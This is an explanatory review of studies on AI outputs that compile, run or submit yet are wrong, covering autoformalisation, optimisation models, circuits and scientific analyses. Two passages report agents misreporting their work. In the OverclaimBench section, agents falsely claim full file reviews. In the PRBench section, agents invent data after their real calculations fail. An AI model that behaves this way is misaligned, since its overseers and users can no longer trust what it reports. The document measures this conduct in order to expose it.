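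The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, although fewer than a quarter of its answers were wrong. A model that answered almost every question correctly could have an even higher rate if it guessed wrongly on the rest. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, which can change without any loss of knowledge. On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was four points higher.

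### Claimed and actual file reviews

A patch or a short answer can be compared with a test or a reference. But an agent that reviews documents produces a report, and a reader can't easily tell how much work went into it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, presented in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, to compare such reports with logs of what the agents did.

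Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also in Mehta's study, but most of the models were newer, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each job asked the agent to review a set of files and explain the scope of its review. All the files in a job fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent, and a language model then judged whether the agent had acknowledged any gaps in its report. They also planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would find them.

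| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

All 1,140 of these runs produced a review, so the submit rate would be 100%. Yet agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those incomplete reviews they either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The totals exclude 60 runs because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs. With those included, agents opened every file in 30.5% of assigned runs instead of 32.1%.

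Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Incomplete reading is more likely than the false claim to have caused the misses, because agents reported 83% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 2% otherwise. In 18% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it still read less than half of the lines.

The agents that disclosed their gaps missed the most defects. Many of those runs came from the proof-checking job, where defects were harder to find, so this doesn't show that candid agents do worse work. It does show that the honesty of a report and the correctness of a review need to be measured separately. Readers can check the remaining files if they know a review is incomplete, but they have no reason to look if the report falsely claims full coverage.

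Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. In a further experiment with six of the models, they required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Agents then opened every file in more of the runs, but they did not disclose the gap in 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model.

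## Formal statements and solver models that run but say the wrong thing

A submission check shows only that a system produced something. Most pipelines then check whether the output compiles or runs. In mathematics and optimisation, the software that does this is so exact that a pass is easy to mistake for a right answer. A compiler for formal mathematics rejects any badly formed statement, and a good solver finds the true optimum of the model it receives, but neither can check whether its input matches the problem a person had in mind.

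### What a compiler checks in a mathematical statement

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Its main library, Mathlib, contains formal definitions of standard objects such as matrices and groups. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean.

When Lean compiles a statement, it checks that every name exists and that the parts fit together. For example, it rejects a statement that takes the square root of a triangle. Translation benchmarks usually require only the statement, so a system ends its answer with the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a missing proof. Even "2 + 2 = 5" compiles in this form, because it is a well-formed claim about numbers.

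Requiring a proof would rule out false statements, but a translation can be true and still state the wrong theorem. If it leaves out the hard part, it may be easier to prove than the original. When people write the target statement and a system only has to prove it, a proof that Lean accepts is strong evidence of success. In autoformalisation, the system also writes the target statement, and Lean can't check whether that statement is faithful, meaning that it makes the same claim as the original.

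*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about matrices that also works with ordinary numbers. Take a nonempty collection of numbers that contains the product of any two of its members and the reciprocal of each member. The exercise is to prove that it contains 1. For example, if 5 is a member, then so is 1/5, and so is their product, 1.

The exercise assumes that every member has a reciprocal, which rules out 0. Mathlib, however, assigns an inverse to every matrix, using zero when the matrix isn't invertible. The collection that contains only 0 therefore meets all the conditions in the Lean translation, since 0 × 0 is 0 and the "inverse" of 0 is also 0, but it doesn't contain 1. So the Lean statement is false even though the textbook statement is true and the translation compiled without an error.

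This error is subtle enough that one of three human reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2. All three rejected another translation, about when a function has a logarithm. The original requires the function to turn every loop in a region into a loop that can shrink to a point without touching zero. The Lean version requires only that, for every loop, some shrinkable loop exists, which is always true, so the condition has no effect. This is like replacing "every lift has passed its inspection" with "for every lift, some lift somewhere has passed".

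### How often compiling translations are faithful

Zhang and colleagues took 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. They had no official Lean versions to compare answers with, and a statement can have several good translations. So they accepted a translation only if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

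Seven of the eight systems tested translated each statement in a single attempt. The eighth was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could look up Mathlib definitions, get a draft from a specialised model, and repair its work using Lean's error messages.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap in points | Accepted among compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 95% |
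| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 83% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 68% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 37% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 47% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 30% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 42% |

(StepFun-Formalizer and the two Kimina systems have results for only 217 of the statements.)

Every system compiled more translations than the judges accepted, by between 1.3 and 29.5 percentage points. The size of this gap doesn't show how good a system is. Gemini's gap is small mainly because only 65 of its translations compiled, of which the judges accepted 62. The agent has the largest gap but also more than twice as many accepted translations as any other system. Compile rate doesn't reliably predict the ranking by acceptance either, since Kimina-Autoformalizer comes second by compile rate but fifth by acceptance.

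The agent compiled 198 statements and the judges accepted 131 of them, leaving 67 that compiled but were rejected. Because the judges could be wrong, three human reviewers scored all 67 blind. The majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. Translation errors therefore account for at least 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap between compilation and acceptance.

The audit has some weaknesses. Two of the three reviewers were authors of the study, and the reviewers often disagreed. The most lenient accepted 22 of the 67 translations, while the strictest accepted 8 of the 62 they scored. But even the most lenient reviewer rejected 45, which is 19.8 points, so the broad finding doesn't depend on who was on the panel.

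Another expert checked a random sample of 70 translations that the judges had accepted and confirmed 67 of them. If that rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, about 125 were faithful. Adding the 13 that the judges wrongly rejected gives roughly 138, or 61% of the 227 statements. The acceptance rate of 57.7% was slightly below this estimate, but much closer to it than the compile rate of 87.2%.

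Zhang and colleagues also tried the acceptance rule on Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. The rule's verdict matched the human majority on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%). This test is useful because the sample included both accepted and rejected translations and came from a system unrelated to the agent.

Two newer language models reviewed the 145 rejected translations from the seven single-attempt systems, which no human audited, and classed 132 as real errors. Many were obvious once someone looked for them, such as statements that are always true or assumptions that can never hold. Newer translators make fewer errors. In one attempt, 94% of GPT-6 Astra's statements and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% from each. Judging errors probably explain most of the gap between the compilation and acceptance rates.

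### Counting only faithful translations as correct

Reporting both rates avoids the confusion. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) does this for a much larger benchmark of about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. Its main metric, correctness, is the share of all translations that both compile and are faithful, and the paper reports the compile rate beside it.

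Kimina-Autoformalizer's high compile rate was again misleading. On theorems and other statements, 27.3% of its translations compiled, the highest rate of any model, but only 2.3% were correct. ReForm 8B had the highest correctness, 9.8%, and 19.0% of its translations compiled. Definitions were somewhat easier. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, 28.5% of the translated definitions compiled and 16.7% were correct.

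Harder mathematics seems to reduce correctness proportionally more than the compile rate. Patel and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on about 700 items, mostly statements, that rest on the longest chains of earlier definitions. Its output compiled for 14.6% of them, compared with 17–22% for statements in general, depending on the prompt, and was correct for 2.6%, compared with 7–8%. The compile rate therefore understates how much harder these items were.

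The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged faithfulness. On 200 test examples, this grader agreed with human labels on 75% of statements and 80% of definitions. But grading errors probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if the grader had wrongly rejected a quarter of Kimina's compiling translations, about two-thirds of all its compiling translations would still be unfaithful. More importantly, Patel and colleagues tested only open-weight translators, so the low rates don't show what the best commercial models can do.

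### Optimal solutions to the wrong problem

An optimisation model can also be correct in form but wrong in meaning. Suppose a company wants the cheapest delivery schedule. Someone has to express this as variables (which van goes where), an objective (the total cost) and constraints (no van may carry more than its limit). A program called a solver then searches for the best values of the variables. It reports the status OPTIMAL when it establishes that no better solution to the model exists, within a small numerical tolerance.

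A solver's OPTIMAL status applies only to the model it received. If that model leaves out the vans' weight limits, the solver can report OPTIMAL for a schedule that would overload them.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, tested 11 language models on each of 561 optimisation problems (6,171 evaluations). Each language model read a problem description and wrote code to build a model for Gurobi, a commercial solver. The researchers ran the code on fixed data and counted an answer as correct if Gurobi returned the status OPTIMAL and the objective value, such as the total cost, matched a verified reference to about one part in a million.

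Gurobi reported OPTIMAL in 4,602 evaluations (74.6%), and 4,264 of these had the right value (69.1% of all evaluations). The other 338, or 7.3% of the OPTIMAL results, were silent failures, so OPTIMAL was much better evidence of a right answer than compilation was for most of the Lean translators. Most of the 1,907 unsuccessful evaluations were easy to spot, because 1,569 never reached OPTIMAL. In those, the language model didn't produce usable code, the program crashed or the solver stopped with another status.

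The remaining silent failures matter because they change how some models rank. The table includes three pairs of models that swap places when wrong answers no longer count, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on both measures.

| Language model | OPTIMAL | Correct | OPTIMAL but wrong | Correct among OPTIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 522 | 512 | 10 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 478 | 442 | 36 | 92% |
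| GPT-5.5 | 470 | 447 | 23 | 95% |
| GLM-5.1 | 430 | 390 | 40 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 421 | 394 | 27 | 94% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 369 | 313 | 56 | 85% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 348 | 315 | 33 | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had eight more OPTIMAL results than GPT-5.5 but five fewer correct answers. A difference of five tasks out of 561 is too small to establish that GPT-5.5 is better. Silent failure counts differ more, and they matter to anyone who acts on the results without checking them. About one in seven of Qwen 3 32B's OPTIMAL results was wrong, compared with about one in fifty of Gemini's.

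This check also doesn't measure speed, which was Li and colleagues' main interest. For every language model, most programs that gave the right value took longer to solve than a version written with expert techniques. On large problems, a correct but slow solver model may be of little practical use.

### Right values from flawed models

Li and colleagues' correctness test is much stricter than checking the solver's status, but a flawed model can still pass because the test compares only one number on one set of data.

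For example, suppose a factory makes x sedans and y SUVs. A sedan earns $20 and takes one hour of labour, while an SUV earns $50 and takes two hours. If C hours of labour are available, the right model is:

maximise 20x + 50y, subject to x + 2y ≤ C

(Neither x nor y can be negative.) Now suppose a language model adds a limit that nobody asked for, x + y ≤ 40. Solving both versions gives these results:

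| Labour available | Right model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 40 SUVs, $2,000 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 |
| 200 hours | 100 SUVs, $5,000 | 40 SUVs, $2,000 |

SUVs earn more per hour of labour, so the best plan is to make only SUVs. With 80 hours, the factory has enough labour for only 40 vehicles, so the model's false limit doesn't change the answer. A benchmark that tested only this case would mark the flawed model as correct. With 200 hours, following the same model's plan would cost the factory $3,000.

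This example is adapted from *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where a sedan earns $30. At that price, the correct model would make 80 sedans from 80 hours of labour and earn $2,400, so the two values would differ.

Missing constraints can escape notice in the same way. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) reports a case in which a language model formulated the problem of assigning aircraft to routes. The model omitted two of the four required constraints, the capacity limits and the rule that certain variables must be 0 or 1, and added one that wasn't in the reference. The objective value was still correct. Omitting a constraint doesn't change that value if the best solution satisfies the constraint anyway, which is probably what happened here. With fuller flights or fewer aircraft, the same formulation might have produced an impossible plan.

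Some of Li and colleagues' 4,264 correct answers may therefore have come from flawed models. Nobody knows how many, because they checked the mathematics by hand only in selected cases. The 69.1% is best read as the share of values that were correct for the data supplied.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, ORGEval, compares the models themselves by representing each as a network with a node for every variable and every constraint. A link joins each variable to each constraint it appears in, and is labelled with the number that multiplies the variable in that constraint. In the factory example, the flawed model's network has an extra constraint node, so it differs from the correct model's network however much labour is available.

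Variable names and the order of constraints shouldn't affect the comparison. ORGEval therefore colours each node according to its properties, repeatedly updates the colour to reflect the node's neighbours, and then compares the two networks' final sets of colours. Different networks can occasionally end up with the same colours. Wang and colleagues proved that this can't happen when both networks meet a certain symmetry condition. Every reference model in their benchmark meets it.

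The ORGEval paper tested its own method and the comparison of solver values on five random sets of data per problem. Comparing solver values was impossible for more than 60% of the models, because the random data often left no solution that met all the constraints. Among the rest, about 6% of pairs had matching values on some sets of data but not on others. ORGEval's results never changed with the data.

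ORGEval's verdicts can be consistent but wrong because it allows changes only in names and order. It therefore rejects valid reformulations, including one that adds a harmless helper variable. In one of Li and colleagues' problems, the expert solution works out a price for scarce labour. ORGEval would treat this model as different from one that chooses production quantities directly, even though both reach the same optimum. Its scores are better read as a minimum for the share of models that are right, whereas the share whose values match on one set of data is closer to a maximum.

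The same caution applies to the scores on Wang and colleagues' own benchmark of 394 problems. The best language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, matched the reference on 54.8% of problems, although only 2.3% of their programs failed to compile. About 43% of their programs therefore compiled but did not match the reference. Some of these must be flawed solver models and some may be valid reformulations, but the proportions are unknown. OpenAI's o3 had fewer compile errors (0.8%) but also fewer matches (48.0%). These language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date as a measure of current ability.

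A less strict option would be to solve both models on several data sets, chosen so that each constraint affects the best solution in at least one. In the factory example, a second test with 200 hours of labour would expose the false limit, and a valid reformulation would still pass.

### Circuits that compile and fail simulation

In hardware design, engineers can simulate a circuit and compare its outputs with the expected ones. *CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that describes circuits in a language embedded in Lean. The compiler catches structural mistakes, such as adding an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one. The researchers then translated the designs into SystemVerilog, a standard hardware language, and simulated them on four benchmarks.

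| Benchmark | Problems | Compiled | Passed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 156 | 99.4% | 83.3% |
| ResBench | 56 | 98.2% | 78.6% |
| RTLLM | 50 | 98.0% | 68.0% |
| CVDP | 168 | 91.1% | 40.5% |

The compile rates are all above 90%, but the simulation rates range from 40.5% to 83.3%. This may be partly because the agent received the compiler's error messages but not the simulation results, so it could repair only structural faults. In a separate run, a memory circuit passed all of Lean's checks even though its signal for when the memory is full was wrong.

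The stricter compiler did not lead to more working circuits. Xiong and colleagues gave the same language model the same number of turns to write SystemVerilog directly, again with compiler feedback. The SystemVerilog designs passed simulation more often on all four benchmarks, even on VerilogEval and RTLLM, where fewer of them compiled.

In their abstract, Xiong and colleagues report the compile rates and add that 95.4–100% of the designs that passed simulation also completed the steps needed to lay out a physical chip. They don't give the simulation pass rates there, so readers can't tell how many of the original problems those percentages cover. On CVDP, 66 of the 68 designs that passed simulation (97.1%) completed the layout steps. Those 66 designs account for 39% of the 168 problems.

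## Scientific analyses and simulations that finish with wrong results

Simulation exposed the faulty circuits in the last section because engineers knew in advance what the outputs should be. A scientific analysis is harder to check. It often ends in a claim such as "delivery workers complete 18% more lunchtime orders on very hot days", and readers may believe it because the program ran and the claim matches the figure, even if the data don't support it.

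### The path from data to claim

Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *SCIRIGOR*, built a benchmark to test that support. It has 100 cases from 27 published studies, on subjects ranging from research funding to asteroids. In each case, an AI agent receives a scientific question, the data and some background on the study. It must submit a program, numerical results, a figure and a list of short claims, and running the program must reproduce the other three. The main path is:

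data → transformation → result → claim

The transformation step includes choosing the right rows and converting the numbers. Separately, the figure must show the right quantities and support the claim.

One case is about how the workload of food-delivery workers changes in extreme heat. The data tables give each estimate on a logarithmic scale, so the agent must convert every value x to a percentage with the formula 100(eˣ − 1). For lunchtimes above 40 °C, the estimate is about 0.166, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.119 to 0.212. These convert to an 18.0% increase, with an interval of 12.6% to 23.6%.

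An agent could convert the estimate to a percentage but not the ends of its interval. The results file and the figure would then both pair an 18.0% increase with an interval from 0.12 to 0.21. The program would still run without an error, and the agent could still write the correct sentence. A grader that read only that sentence would mark this silent failure as correct.

### Scoring the weakest link

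Liu and colleagues give each step on a path, and each connection between steps, a score s between 0 and 1. A path is only as good as its weakest part, so its score is the lowest of these. If there are several accepted ways to support a claim, the best path counts:

S(path type) = max over accepted paths of (min of s along the path)

The score for the claim is then the lowest of three numbers:

S(claim) = min(S(computation), S(figure), F)

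F measures how accurate the claim itself is, including its direction, size and scope.

Suppose an agent in the food-delivery case stores the right numbers but draws the interval on the wrong scale in one chart. It draws a second chart correctly, and the benchmark accepts either type of chart. The scores below are invented and leave out the connections between steps.

| Path | Data | Transformation | Numbers or marks | Path score |
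|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results file | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Curve with shaded band | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Points with error bars | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The better chart scores 0.8. If the claim scores 1.0, the final score is min(0.9, 0.8, 1.0), or 0.8. Without the second chart, the final score would be 0.2, because other scores can't offset a misleading figure. A simple average of the remaining seven scores would be 0.87, which would hide the problem.

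Taking the best accepted path avoids penalizing agents for using a valid method other than the original study's. Experts listed the accepted alternatives in advance, and they review methods that aren't on the list. Liu and colleagues also report a much harsher measure, the strict chain. A run completes this chain only if the program runs, every required claim has full support, no main claim lacks support and the figure meets all its fixed requirements.

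### Where the analyses failed

The study tested 11 configurations, each a model with a setting for how much it reasons. The table shows six. Result fidelity measures how well the agent's numbers and methods match an independent calculation.

| Configuration | Programs that ran | Result fidelity | Claims agreeing with the agent's own results | Strict chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 100% | 68.2% | 93.4% | 18.0% |
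| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 100% | 64.7% | 90.0% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 79% | 36.4% | 73.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 40.6% | 71.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47% | 18.2% | 46.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 12% | 3.4% | 11.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 at its xhigh setting had the best strict result. All 100 of its programs ran, but it completed only 18 strict chains. Three other configurations also ran every case but completed only between 11 and 16 strict chains each. None of the 11 configurations used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, so 18% is not the limit of current models.

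The other 82 analyses were not necessarily worthless, because a strict chain can fail over one unsupported claim or a missing feature in the figure. GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh completed 11% of strict chains, but on a related measure based on numerical support for the claims, it succeeded in 45.7% of cases with one input file and 25.0% of cases with five or more.

Ten of the configurations had complete runs of all 100 cases, or 1,000 runs in total. Only 64 completed a strict chain. Liu and colleagues located the earliest failure in each of the other 936 (counts calculated from their percentages).

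| Earliest failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program did not run or a required file was missing | 282 | 30.1% |
| Data selection or transformation | 451 | 48.2% |
| Calculation of the result | 111 | 11.9% |
| Figure, claim or record of sources | 92 | 9.8% |

Failure to run was therefore a serious problem, but errors in preparing the data were more common. These errors can be hard to notice because every later step may be correct. An agent that selects the wrong group of patients can still calculate that group's average correctly and chart it accurately.

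Of the 718 runs in which the program executed, 49.3% had wrong results and 59.6% had wrong transformations. At least 74 runs therefore had a transformation that failed the check but a result that passed. Some of those transformation errors may have been harmless, or the evaluator may have rejected a valid approach. The 49.3% figure is the better measure of how often a program that ran gave a wrong answer.

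### Why agreement is not evidence of correctness

Liu and colleagues found that checking an agent's claims against its own numbers, as someone without a reference answer might do, is almost useless for detecting wrong results. Among executed runs, the claims agreed with the results 91.8% of the time when the results were right and 91.0% of the time when they were wrong.

These rates imply that the claims and results agreed in about 656 of the 718 runs, and about 322 of those 656 had wrong results. A user who kept only the runs where the two agreed would have wrong results in 49% of them, almost exactly the same share as before the check.

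Checking that an agent's claims match its results doesn't show that the results are right, because the agent writes its claims from those results. If it forgets the conversion in the food-delivery case, its result for the hottest days will be 0.166. It may then report an increase of 0.166%, and the claim and the result will agree. Agents are good at reporting their numbers accurately, even when the numbers are wrong. Disagreement is still worth fixing, since it means that at least one part of the submission is wrong. But evidence that the result is right has to come from work independent of the agent's, such as a separate calculation on the original data.

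Checking whether the results agreed with the figures was somewhat more informative. This check passed 97.3% of runs with right results and 82.2% of runs with wrong ones. About 45% of the runs that passed still had wrong results.

Agents can make the same mistake when they test their own work. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate scientific software through a computer's screen, keyboard and mouse, includes a task to align a radar image with an ordinary satellite image. Claude Fable 5.1 chose four matching points, fitted the alignment to them and reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels, measured on those same four points. At 104 independent points, the error was 216 pixels.

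In a chemistry task, Claude Opus 5 drew a complicated molecule from a picture and got part of its three-dimensional arrangement wrong. It then converted the drawn structure to another file format and back, and recalculated the formula. These steps preserved the mistake because they started from the same drawing. Comparing the drawing with the original picture could have exposed it.

### Checking simulations without a reference answer

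Simulations present a similar problem, because researchers often run them to find an answer nobody knows. But the answer must obey mathematical and physical rules, and software can test some of these automatically. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) used such tests to look for silent failures.

In Yang's system, one agent turns a request into a specification that lists the equations, the starting conditions, the conditions at the edges, the required output and the acceptable error. The Judge Agent then makes five checks before another agent writes and runs the program:

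- The units in the equations are consistent.
- The starting and edge conditions are complete and compatible.
- The problem has a single stable solution, and the chosen method will approach it as the steps get smaller.
- The specification describes the right type of problem.
- The calculation will fit within the available computing resources.

The third check includes the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition, which limits the size of the time steps. For a wave moving at speed c, a simple method with grid spacing Δx and time step Δt typically requires:

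c × Δt / Δx ≤ 1

A simulated wave must not cross more than one grid cell in a single time step. If sound travels at 340 metres per second and each cell is 1 metre wide, the time step can be at most about 0.003 seconds. A longer step can make the simulation unstable even if every equation is right.

After the program has run, the Judge examines the solution. It checks, for example, whether mass or energy has appeared from nowhere, whether a symmetrical problem has a symmetrical solution and whether any values are physically impossible. In one test, a program reconstructed a simulated CT scan. Without the Judge, the program assumed the scanner had turned through 360 degrees instead of 180. It finished normally, but the image had doubled edges and 5,326 physically impossible negative values.

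Yang tested the system on 134 problems. Without the Judge, 56 (42%) ended in silent failure. Checks before the simulation ran reduced this to 8 (6%), and checks on the solution reduced it further to 2 (1.5%).

The 134 problems include 12 that Yang used to design the checks and 50 that he wrote to probe the system's limits, so 1.5% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The other 72 are better evidence because twelve outside scientists each supplied six problems they had already solved in their own research, and an independent coordinator collected them all before the system attempted any. The system solved 64 of these (89%) with the Judge, compared with 53% without it. On the 24 hardest problems, the success rate rose from 29% to 79%.

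Of the remaining eight problems, the Judge rejected five, three of them correctly because they had no well-defined solution. The system ran out of memory on two and gave a wrong answer on only one. Without the Judge, it gave wrong answers on 47% of the 72 problems.

These results are impressive but need independent confirmation. Yang is the only author and founded the company developing the system, a conflict of interest he declares. Three outside researchers repeated the tests on the 12 development problems, where success was to be expected, but not on the 72.

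The checks also depend on the specification. For four of 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete requests, the specification contained wrong equations. Yang reports in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75%. An equation can have consistent units and a stable solution and still describe the wrong system, just as an optimisation solver can find the best answer to the wrong problem. The two remaining silent failures had a different cause. One involved a structure about to buckle and the other a fluid flow near a critical speed. Several solutions can satisfy the equations in such cases, and the Judge could not identify the correct one.

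Reading the code may reveal some of these errors. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) took 32 working simulation programs for heat, waves and fluids and made a faulty version of each, for example by reversing a sign or disabling a step. The faulty versions still ran. Gemini 3.7 Flash at its high reasoning setting judged 93% of programs correctly from the code alone, and running tests added 1.9 percentage points.

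The older Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected faulty programs for the wrong reason. Even at its high setting, 31% of its explanations for these correct rejections missed every planted fault. A developer who relied on those explanations might change a line that was already correct. The planted faults often produced values that grew without limit or were not numbers, so Berman and colleagues' results may overstate how well models would detect a slightly wrong coefficient.

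### Small mistakes in research software

Agents often get details slightly wrong when they write scientific code. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers, writing all the code themselves. The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering the required files and 78% for understanding the method, but 43% for its code and 21% for the accuracy of its data. Its overall score was 34%, because accuracy had the largest weight. No agent scored above 90% on all four measures for any paper.

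GPT-5.3-Codex is several versions old, so these percentages are out of date. The errors remain useful as examples of what an execution check would miss:

- A program for shaping laser pulses left out a step that puts frequencies in the right order. This moved the pulse 500 femtoseconds away from its proper position, and almost nothing remained in the part of the output that the task required.
- A simulation of atoms losing electrons reversed a threshold condition and so excluded the main ways in which this happens.
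- A model of an atomic nucleus used simplified equations. Its total energies and radii were reasonable, but the energies of single particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 million.

The nuclear example is particularly misleading because someone who checked only the radius might have trusted the rest of the results. Other programs converged on stable but wrong solutions. Convergence means that further steps barely change the answer, which can happen even when the answer is wrong.

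Some agents didn't perform the required calculation. In a simulation of interacting quantum particles, one agent wrote what looked like a complete program but generated the data for the figures from a formula with fixed constants, which the instructions prohibited. Qiu and colleagues found that agents tended to invent data after the real calculation had crashed, run too slowly or failed to converge. The resulting files had the right format, so they would have passed a check for completed output.

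Newer models succeed more often but still make silent errors. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on 85 difficult tasks in research software for subjects such as plasma physics and ocean modelling. Agents had an hour to repair a fault or rebuild a missing part, and passed only if the output matched a hidden reference within a set tolerance. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, 67.1%, and OpenAI's Astra reached 63.1%.

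Geng and colleagues reviewed 358 attempts by these two systems with a model's help; 125 of the attempts failed. The most common cause was a mismatch with a convention in the existing software, which accounted for 71.4% of Fable's failures and 64.9% of Astra's. In one task, both systems left out a rule about when to keep the previous time step. Their programs ran and matched the reference at low resolution, but diverged from it at high resolution. In another, every attempt kept too few digits of one coefficient, which made the results wrong for one chemical tracer but not for another.

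Tests that the agents wrote themselves did not always help. In nine failed attempts across three tasks about how gas cools, agents changed the same natural logarithm to a base-10 logarithm, although the real faults were elsewhere. In one of these tasks, the agent ran its changed program repeatedly and got matching results, which showed that the program was repeatable but did not test whether the repair was right.

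These explanations are less certain than the success rates. No one independently repeated the review, and 17 failures remained unexplained. Some supposed errors may also have been valid alternatives, since Geng and colleagues accept that a legitimate method can disagree with the reference.

### When agents fail to finish

Execution is still the main obstacle for some systems. Qwen-AgentWorld ran only 12 of the 100 analyses in Liu and colleagues' study, so it could score at most 12%. In Geng and colleagues' study, Qwen ran out of time on 37.3% of attempts. Claude Haiku never ran out of time, but on 74.9% of attempts its work scored no better than the faulty code it started with. More time might help Qwen, but Haiku needs to get more of its finished work right.

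Failure to deliver was especially common in *OSWorld-Science*, which analysed 1,530 runs by 12 models. After excluding 28 runs that ended for technical reasons or had unclear outcomes, it found that agents delivered no real answer in 667 runs and delivered something in 835, of which 402 received full credit. These proportions varied greatly with the software, as this selection shows.

| Software | Runs | Delivered an answer | Full credit | Full credit among delivered |
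|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSYS (engineering simulation) | 167 | 76 | 66 | 87% |
| SAS and R (statistics) | 228 | 215 | 144 | 67% |
| QuPath (microscope images) | 274 | 140 | 48 | 34% |
| Chemistry tools | 505 | 206 | 28 | 14% |
| All software | 1,502 | 835 | 402 | 48% |

With ANSYS, agents produced an answer in fewer than half the runs, but most of those answers were right. With statistical software, they nearly always produced some output, and most failures came from wrong or incomplete content. In chemistry, both missing answers and wrong or incomplete content were problems. Because of the selection effect described earlier, the last column is not a fair ranking of difficulty.

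The benchmark's setup can also cause missing answers. Twenty-two of the chemistry tasks named a drawing program that the benchmark's designers hadn't installed. Agents could still write the required file without it, but the missing program came up in 76 of the 145 runs that delivered nothing on these tasks. Most runs without an answer, in chemistry and elsewhere, ended because the agent ran out of steps or time.

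A model can also do the analysis correctly but score poorly because it doesn't save the answer. In one statistics task, Kimi K3 uploaded two data files to SAS Studio, wrote a program and had the correct test statistics on the screen at step 82. It reached its limit at step 85, before it had saved an output file. It scored 0.08 out of 1, all of it for leaving the input files unchanged. GPT-6 Astra started the same task in SAS Studio, switched to R while SAS Studio was loading, and received full marks after 12 steps.

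## What happens when systems are tuned to run without errors

If a system's programs often crash, a developer can let it retry, show it the error messages or train it to write programs that run. All three methods aim to raise execution success. They also improve correctness only if some of the programs that replace the crashed ones return correct answers.

### Retrying until a program runs

Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability 0.2, runs but gives a wrong answer with probability 0.3, and crashes with probability 0.5. The system tries again after every crash and stops at the first program that runs. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of the first n crash is 0.5ⁿ, so:

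P(runs within n attempts) = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

Among programs that run, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, are right. Retrying can't change that share, because the system stops without knowing whether the answer is right. Therefore:

P(correct within n attempts) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Attempts allowed | Runs | Correct | Runs but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 35% | 52.5% |
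| 5 | 96.9% | 38.8% | 58.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 40% | 60% |

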